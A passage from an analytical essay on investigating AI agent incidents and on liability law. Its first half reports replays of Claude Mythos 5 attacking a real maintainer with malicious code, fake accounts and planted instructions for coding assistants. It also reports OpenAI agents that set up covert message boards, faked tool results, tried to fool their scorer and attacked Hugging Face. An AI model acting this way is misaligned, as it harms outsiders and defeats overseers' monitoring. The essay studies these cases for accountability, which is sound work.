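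The method can't trace an agent that runs on its operator's own hardware, or one that has stopped reading anything the authority can reach. The matplotlib agent was active on GitHub, so a code in a reply might have worked if it was using a hosted model. Even then, the search would lead to an account, which may not identify a person. If a business builds its agent on a platform such as HubSpot's, the account with the model provider may belong to the platform, which would have to search its own records for the customer.

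Finding the session would also help an investigator find the cause. Chocron and colleagues assume a system in which the provider logs the input and output of every call to the model, so the log would include the text the matplotlib agent read before it wrote the attack. The investigator would still need the operator's records to learn what permissions the agent had and what its tools did with the model's commands, unless the framework had included that information in the model's input.

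## What did the investigations of the 2026 incidents establish?

Two incidents in July 2026 left investigators with far better records than most firms will have. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the other, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI could rerun Mythos 5 and see what changed its behaviour. The outside investigators at OpenAI couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, so they inferred why it acted as it did from what it had written at the time.

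### Replay as an experiment

A replay tests a suspected cause by running an agent many times from a recorded situation, with and without that factor, and comparing how often the harm occurs. Suppose the firm with the salary budget suspects its agent's March note about "the project group". It restores the June situation and runs the agent 200 times with the note and 200 times without it. If the agent emails the budget to the contractors in 54 runs with the note (27%) and 4 without it (2%), the difference is 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 31 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The difference is also an estimate of κ, Hu and colleagues' measure of a factor's contribution. But it describes how the note changes the rate across many runs, and the June email could still have been one of the few that would have gone to the contractors without the note.

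Investigators need many replays to reproduce a rare harm. If an agent picks the wrong group once in 2,000 emails, 25 replays of the whole task will almost certainly show no mistakes. Even a factor that causes harm 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of causing none in 25 runs. Starting the replay just before the bad decision makes the harm more frequent, but then the experiment doesn't test how the agent came to face that decision.

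If the original harm was serious, the replay also has to run in a simulated environment, which a capable model may detect. The model may then attack more freely if it classifies the target as fake, or behave better than usual if it classifies the situation as a possible test of its conduct. Sometimes nobody can restore the original conditions because the provider has changed or withdrawn the model.

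### The attack during a UK test

AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts across two such exercises.

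In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to mislead other people's AI coding assistants. None of this worked, and UK AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the activity on 28 July, after noticing unusual data leaving its systems.

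AISI said its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", The Record reports. According to Cyber Daily, it had set tasks with no apparent solution, which it said "pushed" the models towards more transgressive ideas. It also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

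### What the replays changed

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by correcting the supposed mistake.

Investigators took the recorded run at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, and had the software summarize the history. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another program made up realistic tool results so that nothing reached the real maintainer.

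There were 25 runs for each of nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, or 225 runs in all. The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 runs out of 25, which puts the true rate at 86% or more with the usual 95% confidence. ("Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about its situation instead of letting it continue the task. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So it could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task.

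In a further test, Järviniemi and colleagues kept the 16 clarifications and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they understandably find concerning. The other 22 runs matter more for finding the cause, because the model responded much more to an instruction than to information about who would suffer. The 16 statements of fact had made no visible difference, but the explicit prohibition reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12% (the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%).

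This makes AISI's decision not to forbid social engineering a plausible contributing cause. The replay doesn't prove this, because the prohibition came late, in a summary, and in addition to the clarifications. An instruction at the start of the task might have worked better or worse. Testing that would mean rerunning the whole exercise many times with and without the instruction, since only nine of the 43 original runs went wrong.

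Because of the late starting point, the 100% is the rate for a model that had already chosen its victim and written its code, not the overall rate for Mythos 5 in exercises of this kind. Part of the attack had already happened by then, and models that stopped attacking usually did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

### Did Mythos 5 think the maintainer was simulated?

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, tending to reach whatever conclusion would let it finish its task acceptably. Attacking was allowed if the maintainer was part of the exercise, so in their view the model found reasons to believe that the maintainer was part of it.

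Investigators listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. It took the file as a sign of an AI maintainer or planted bait, but many human programmers keep one. In 12% of its answers, it cited the 2026 date, although that date was correct.

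Three findings support their interpretation, with different strengths:

- All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was in fact real. Arguments for the truth are more likely to be good ones, so even an unbiased but careless model would make most of its bad arguments on the other side.
- Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.
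- As Mythos 5 got further into the task, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. That is what motivated reasoning would predict, and it is the hardest of the three to explain in another way.

Inattention may explain some of the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model apparently didn't need to justify the harm because it didn't consider it, or at least didn't write about it. If so, a direct question about harm would change the outcome by raising the subject. Investigators could test this by asking the question during the task, leaving the answer in the context and letting the model continue. If the attacks stopped, inattention would be the better explanation.

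The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made finishing seem acceptable. They say their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training. They also warn that this kind of reasoning makes traces less useful for monitoring. After a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

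### Newer models attacked less

The replays covered ten models in 2,250 runs, and the attack continued in 42% of the runs. In the main comparison of seven models, only Opus 5.5 never continued it. The other six often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

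A second experiment used 100 invented cybersecurity exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. It measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
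|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
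| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The attack rate alone can be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mostly because it saw practical difficulties, so it might try in an easier exercise. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with a larger context window. GPT-6 Astra nearly always stated that its tools were returning invented results, which they were, so its 32% attack rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. Its attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

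Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned being tested in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right. That seems correct, because both factors changed together from one model to the next. To separate them, researchers would need a test that the newer models don't recognise, or a way to vary the models' suspicion while keeping everything else the same.

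Anthropic and AISI agree on the main facts. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and Anthropic judged its conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty. Their agreement is some evidence that the findings are right, since Anthropic had a commercial reason to judge its own model less harshly. But the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their reports aren't fully independent. AISI also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is now reviewing the transcripts separately.

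### Reading the traces of the Hugging Face attack

METR had already investigated the larger incident at OpenAI. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. About 700 of those later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

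In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the safety lab Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

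#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased the others. They state that the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

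The investigators also had no access to the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was a reasonable safety measure. Although the investigators could read what the model had written in July, they couldn't rerun it with one factor changed to see whether it would attack again.

The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple text search. To check that this set was nearly complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for where an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for nearly all the others. Any firm that receives logs from a supplier could run the same check if it has an independent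 record to sample from.

#### Who did the reading

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked selected passages by hand.

The investigators acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses were unreliable. One missed a large part of the data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, the model did not make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not rule out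 that it lied in its analysis, although they saw no case of this.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They had faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would have been much harder to find.

#### How they inferred a motive

The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them could not do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks specify a weakness that cannot be used to break in. Agents given such a task looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible source of information about how that program worked.

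To test this explanation, the investigators had the analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag each one with every motive it expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
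| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also classified agents by primary motive, with about 60% trying to understand the scoring program and about 30% trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and they add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

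Nearly all these agents therefore very likely wanted information about scoring. It is less certain that this was their *main* motive, because 89 of the 100 also wanted solutions or records, and an agent might have wanted the records to learn about scoring. All 100 joined within about an hour, after the attack had started to succeed, so their motives may differ from those of the agents that had begun looking for a way in two days earlier. However, the wider transcripts support the investigators' view, since many agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

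Much of the agents' written reasoning was incriminating, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse, although such reasoning can leave out real influences. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

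The agents were also mistaken in their main worry, which was that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark expected, so an agent could have submitted its answer and passed. Much of their research, including the attack, was aimed at getting past the nonexistent check. If the investigators are right about the motive, accurate information about scoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though probably not the cheating. A replay could test this if OpenAI made the model available again.

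### "Rogue agents" and design choices

The investigators at OpenAI mainly asked why the agents acted as they did. Articles in Tech Policy Press in September and November 2026 argued that calling such systems "rogue agents" hides the company's design choices. Railway's chief executive had used similar language about the PocketOS deletion.

According to METR's report, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days, on a shared server that did not keep their activity separate. It turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as is common in such tests. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage on the server. OpenAI investigated, moved to a fresh copy of the server and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board. California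 has since sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

"Rogue" still describes something real, because many agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, which limited each agent to one specified weakness in one piece of software. Nobody at OpenAI asked them to attack Hugging Face.

Both accounts can be true because they involve causes at different levels. The agents' interest in the scoring program explains why they targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI's set-up explains how hundreds of agents with that interest could find each other and act on it. Training presumably explains why a model would keep going after recognising that it was out of bounds. Each of these causes may well pass the but-for test, as both the model's decision and the overly broad token did in the PocketOS case.

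The AISI replays are better evidence on this point than anything from OpenAI, because they varied both the model and its instructions. In the same recorded situation, Mythos 5 kept attacking and Opus 5.5 never did, so the choice of model mattered, unless Opus 5.5 was just behaving well for a test. An explicit prohibition prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks, so the instructions mattered too. In that case, the model came from Anthropic and the instructions from AISI. But OpenAI both trained its model and set up the experiment, so a cause "in the model" was still a result of the company's choices.

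UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines why the model misbehaved and separately states that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. An investigation that covers only the model or only the environment can leave readers thinking the other didn't matter. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions and their conduct, and the seventh, which OpenAI asked to add, was whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to cooperate in certain cases. This might explain much of the behaviour, but the investigators could not pursue it.

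According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to go beyond the facts of an incident, including the agents' reasoning, to its root causes, such as particular training runs that reinforced the behaviour. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to examine separate incidents involving Anthropic's models, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Even a developer's own access may not be enough to explain an incident. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two other cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

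## Who answers for the harm when its cause cannot be shown?

Suppose a company sells a home agent by subscription and runs it on its own servers, which makes the company the operator. The model comes from a large AI provider, and a skill from a third firm supplies the outdoor temperature. One night in January, while a customer is away, the agent turns off her heating. It is −10 °C outside, so the pipes freeze and burst, and the repairs cost her €18,000.

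Engineers suspect that the agent mistook 14 degrees Fahrenheit, which is minus 10 Celsius, for a mild 14 degrees Celsius. The skill may have left out the unit, the operator's framework may have dropped it, or the model may have misread a correct figure. Nobody can check which happened, because the log contains only the command to the heating system. The engineers' best guess is a 45% chance that the skill caused the error, 30% that the model did and 25% that the framework did.

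### What the customer has to prove

To win an ordinary negligence claim, she must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. American and English courts usually require her to show that each point is more likely than not. Each of the three companies is less than 50% likely to have caused her loss, so a court that considered them one at a time could dismiss all three claims, even if everyone agreed that one of the three parts had failed.

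She also has little evidence beyond a burst pipe and a message in an app, while the companies hold the code, the test results and whatever logs exist. Each company has a reason to prefer an explanation in which one of the others is at fault.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this "problem of many hands" in a 1996 article on accountability and computers. Nguyen and colleagues count it among four familiar barriers to accountability, along with dismissing harms as bugs, blaming a scapegoat, and owning a system while disclaiming liability for it.

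When several parties are involved in a harm, responsibility can be unclear for two different reasons. In the heating case, one company probably made the mistake, but nobody knows which. A better log would probably have shown who it was. In the PocketOS case, most of the facts were clear, but several parties had contributed to the deletion, so the case needed a rule for dividing responsibility among them.

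The customer's best argument may be that the operator should have set a minimum indoor temperature. A limit of, say, 8 °C would have saved the pipes whichever part lost the unit, so its absence passes the but-for test under all three explanations. She would still have to persuade the court that a careful operator would have set one, but she would need a heating engineer for that rather than an expert on neural networks.

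### Older rules for unexplained accidents

Courts dealt with unexplained accidents long before software existed. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper floor onto a man in a Liverpool street. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It usually applies when such accidents rarely happen without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and the injured person did not contribute to it.

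Control is a problem for agents because different companies control different parts of them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court let him call on all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him to explain the injury. The same approach would suit the heating case well, except that the patient had been unconscious in their care. A skill author who has never dealt with the customer could reasonably deny owing her any such duty.

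It is also hard to infer negligence from an agent's mistake, since even a carefully built agent sometimes does something strange. Suppose that 10% of operators are careless, a careless operator's agent causes a given accident once in 500 tasks, and a careful operator's agent causes it once in 2,000. After an accident, the probability that the operator was careless rises from 10% to 31%, but the operator was still probably careful.

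Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Most of the judges inferred negligence from the accident itself, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. Justice Roger Traynor argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been negligent, because it was better placed to prevent such accidents or insure against them. California adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963.

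The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so it matters which product she bases her claim on. If she sues the skill author, she has to show that the skill lost the unit. If she sues the company that sold her the agent, she can argue that the agent as a whole failed, regardless of which part was at fault.

Courts have occasionally divided damages without identifying the cause. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Splitting the heating bill according to the engineers' percentages would similarly cost the skill author €8,100, the model provider €5,400 and the operator €4,500. But the drug was much the same whoever made it, and the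 court could base the shares on sales figures. The percentages for an agent would be engineers' opinions, and some of those engineers would probably be working for the defendants.

### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched that day covered by neither the new law nor the old one from 1985.

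A directive works through national law, so a person generally can't rely on it against a private company in a country that has not yet put it into national law. Member states have until 9 December to do so. Germany's bill had its first reading on 4 March 2026 and is planned to take effect on the deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Two features make this easier, the first of which is a disclosure duty. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who reads them. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. This partly addresses the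 claimant's lack of skill as well as the defendant's secrecy, and it should discourage defendants from answering a request with 30 million pages.

The other feature is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
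| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row is the one that fits a black box. In its introductory notes, the European Union gives the example of a case where proving a causal link would require the claimant to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". She only has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, and then show that the defect or the link is *likely*. She does not have to explain the system's workings or why they are hard to explain.

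The EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in two rulings that Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 it let national courts infer a defect and a causal link in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could be useful in cases about AI agents, since every customer on the same version of a model uses the same weights. But customers give the model different contexts, so a high failure rate among other customers would be weaker evidence than it is for pacemakers.

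### The heating case under the Directive

Suppose the agent went on sale in 2027 and the pipes burst the following January. The damage is to a private home, so it is covered. The operator counts as the manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name.

The customer has a strong claim against the operator. Turning off the heating at −10 °C looks like an obvious malfunction, much like the exploding glass bottle that the European Union uses as an example, and burst pipes are typical of such a fault. If the court agrees, it will presume both the defect and the causal link, and she will not have to show which part lost the unit. The operator could try to prove that the agent worked properly, but it has little evidence because its log contains only the heating command.

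The operator might have a better reply if the claimant had told the agent to save as much energy as possible. The court could then reduce her compensation if it considered the instruction careless, but a mistake by the skill author would not be a reason to reduce it.

Her claims against the other two companies are weaker. Each is liable only if its own component was defective and made the agent defective, and the agent's malfunction does not show which component failed. She could argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a particular component was likely at fault. The Directive sets no percentage for "likely". If it means more than 50%, neither the skill at 45% nor the model at 30% qualifies. If a court accepts a lower probability, it might presume that the skill was defective even though the evidence makes this slightly less probable than not.

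The skill author may also avoid liability because its skill counts as a component only if the operator supplied it or agreed to its use. Making it technically possible to add skills is not enough. The Directive also excludes free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who published the skill would not be liable, but the operator would be if it had built the skill into a commercial product.

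Model providers might also turn to a defence that frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A provider could argue that nobody knows how to find a flaw among billions of weights. This argument seems weak if ordinary testing would have revealed the mistake, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could explain it. According to the European Union's notes, manufacturers also remain liable for harm from products designed to develop unexpected behaviour. Member states may restrict the defence, so liability could vary between countries.

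If the operator pays, it can seek reimbursement from any other company that is liable. Those companies know far more about the agent than the customer does, but they may find the cause no easier to establish. With 45% for the skill and a one-line log, the operator may be unable to prove its case either, in which case it will have to bear the loss.

The disclosure duty also has a gap, because it covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never saved the skill's answer has no record of it to disclose. If the law requires a product to keep logs and the product can't, a court can presume that it was defective. But a home agent, like the office agent, probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so its operator may have no duty to keep logs.

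### Harms that the Directive leaves out

The heating case was favourable to the claimant. Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. Claims for most of the real and imagined harms described so far would fail at this stage, even if the harms had happened in the EU after the new rules took effect.

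| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes in a private home | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Salary budget emailed to contractors | No | A leak or a loss of privacy is not enough by itself |
| PocketOS database deleted | No | The data belonged to a business |
| Yue's email deleted | Only if she never used it for work | Even partly professional use excludes data |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Only if it caused a medically recognised psychological injury | Damage to reputation is not covered |

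People may still have claims under other laws. The employees in the salary email could use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against their employer. A firm that has broken its data protection duties can avoid paying only if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The employees would not need to know why the agent chose the contractors.

The Directive also does little about operators that only use an agent. If the home agent had belonged to a hotel and flooded the flat next door, the neighbour would need an ordinary negligence claim against the hotel, because the hotel would not be the manufacturer. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant for such cases. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault of a system's developer or user had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew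 the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, though some papers from 2026 still rely on it.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has ruled out one possible defence but has not made anything easier to prove. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

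Few defendants had argued that an AI system was itself responsible for the harm, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, identifies none who had succeeded. Its example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount the airline did not offer. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

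Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, says no one still opposed the bill after these amendments.

These exceptions leave most of the problem of many hands unsolved. If the heating case came before a Californian court, the operator couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could still blame the skill author, who could blame the model provider. In the PocketOS case, Railway had neither developed nor used the agent, so the law might not apply to its remark about a "rogue customer AI".

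Foreseeability could be a larger loophole. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warns that learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee. A defendant barred from arguing that the AI acted by itself could still argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. Courts will have to decide how different those two arguments are.

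### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI systems. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

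This argument is like the one about the missing minimum temperature. Investigators are still unsure how training produced the agents' behaviour, but the state doesn't need to know that if better isolation or monitoring would have stopped the attack anyway. The state does have to show that OpenAI had enough warning, which may depend on what the company knew in early July.

The suit claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by the community, and that it violates California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices. The state could win on the second claim by showing that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, regardless of what caused the attack.

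California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the alleged violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the orders are likely to matter more than the fines.

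Even a state government has had trouble getting the evidence. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. METR's investigators had received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, on terms OpenAI had agreed to. If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI disclosed more to METR than to a regulator that could punish it.

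OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general. The state's claims remain allegations, and a judgment is probably a long way off.

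### Is accountability sometimes impossible?

*No One to Blame*, which discusses the matplotlib attack, examines when accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort". Nguyen and colleagues define accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a professional community. The actor has to explain its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences.

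The researchers narrowed 472 search results to 15 papers and added 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal and 7 sociotechnical). From these they derived 20 conditions that can prevent accountability, and turned each into a diagnostic question. One condition is that responsibility is spread across a supply chain, and another is that the person formally responsible has no power to intervene. They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, the matplotlib maintainer's account and *Taming OpenClaw*, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

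That number is less alarming than it sounds, because no AI system is a legal person, a human being or able to understand punishment, so at least three of the conditions hold for every system. As evidence on legal personhood, the paper notes that nobody sought a legal remedy for the attack on the maintainer, but that doesn't show that nobody could have. Several other answers cite OpenClaw's licence, which disclaims all liability, but the maintainer had never agreed to it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous agent may have raised the count.

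"Regardless of effort" also has a narrower meaning than it first appears. It refers to effort within an existing arrangement of people, systems and institutions. New liability rules change that arrangement, so they don't contradict the claim. Nguyen and colleagues place most of their conditions in a middle range that new rules or incentives could resolve in principle. They consider accountability impossible under any arrangement only in the most extreme cases, such as when someone tries to punish the AI itself.

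Someone can still be liable for a harm whose mechanism is hidden, because the AI itself doesn't have to be punished. One of their interviewees compared an AI system to a dog that bites. "You are not going to sue the dog", the interviewee said, but its owner. In California the owner is strictly liable for the bite, and no court has to find out what the dog was thinking. The heating customer could likewise collect €18,000 from the operator without anyone discovering where the unit was lost.

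Nguyen and colleagues would answer that such rules only "relocate or contain" the problem. This is fair by their definition, because accountability includes an explanation as well as a payment. The customer still doesn't know whether her heating will go off again next winter. But a payment from someone who could have prevented the harm is worth a great deal to most injured people, and calling the situation unaccountable hides that.

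Their argument is stronger when the victim can't find the operator, as the matplotlib maintainer couldn't for more than a week. Making the operator liable doesn't help then, but the law can make someone else liable instead. Under the EU Directive, if no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it identifies one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. A similar rule could require the platform that hosts an anonymous agent's accounts to either identify the operator or pay damages. This would be harsh on platforms, and many would respond by banning agents.

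#### Who should be the dog's owner?

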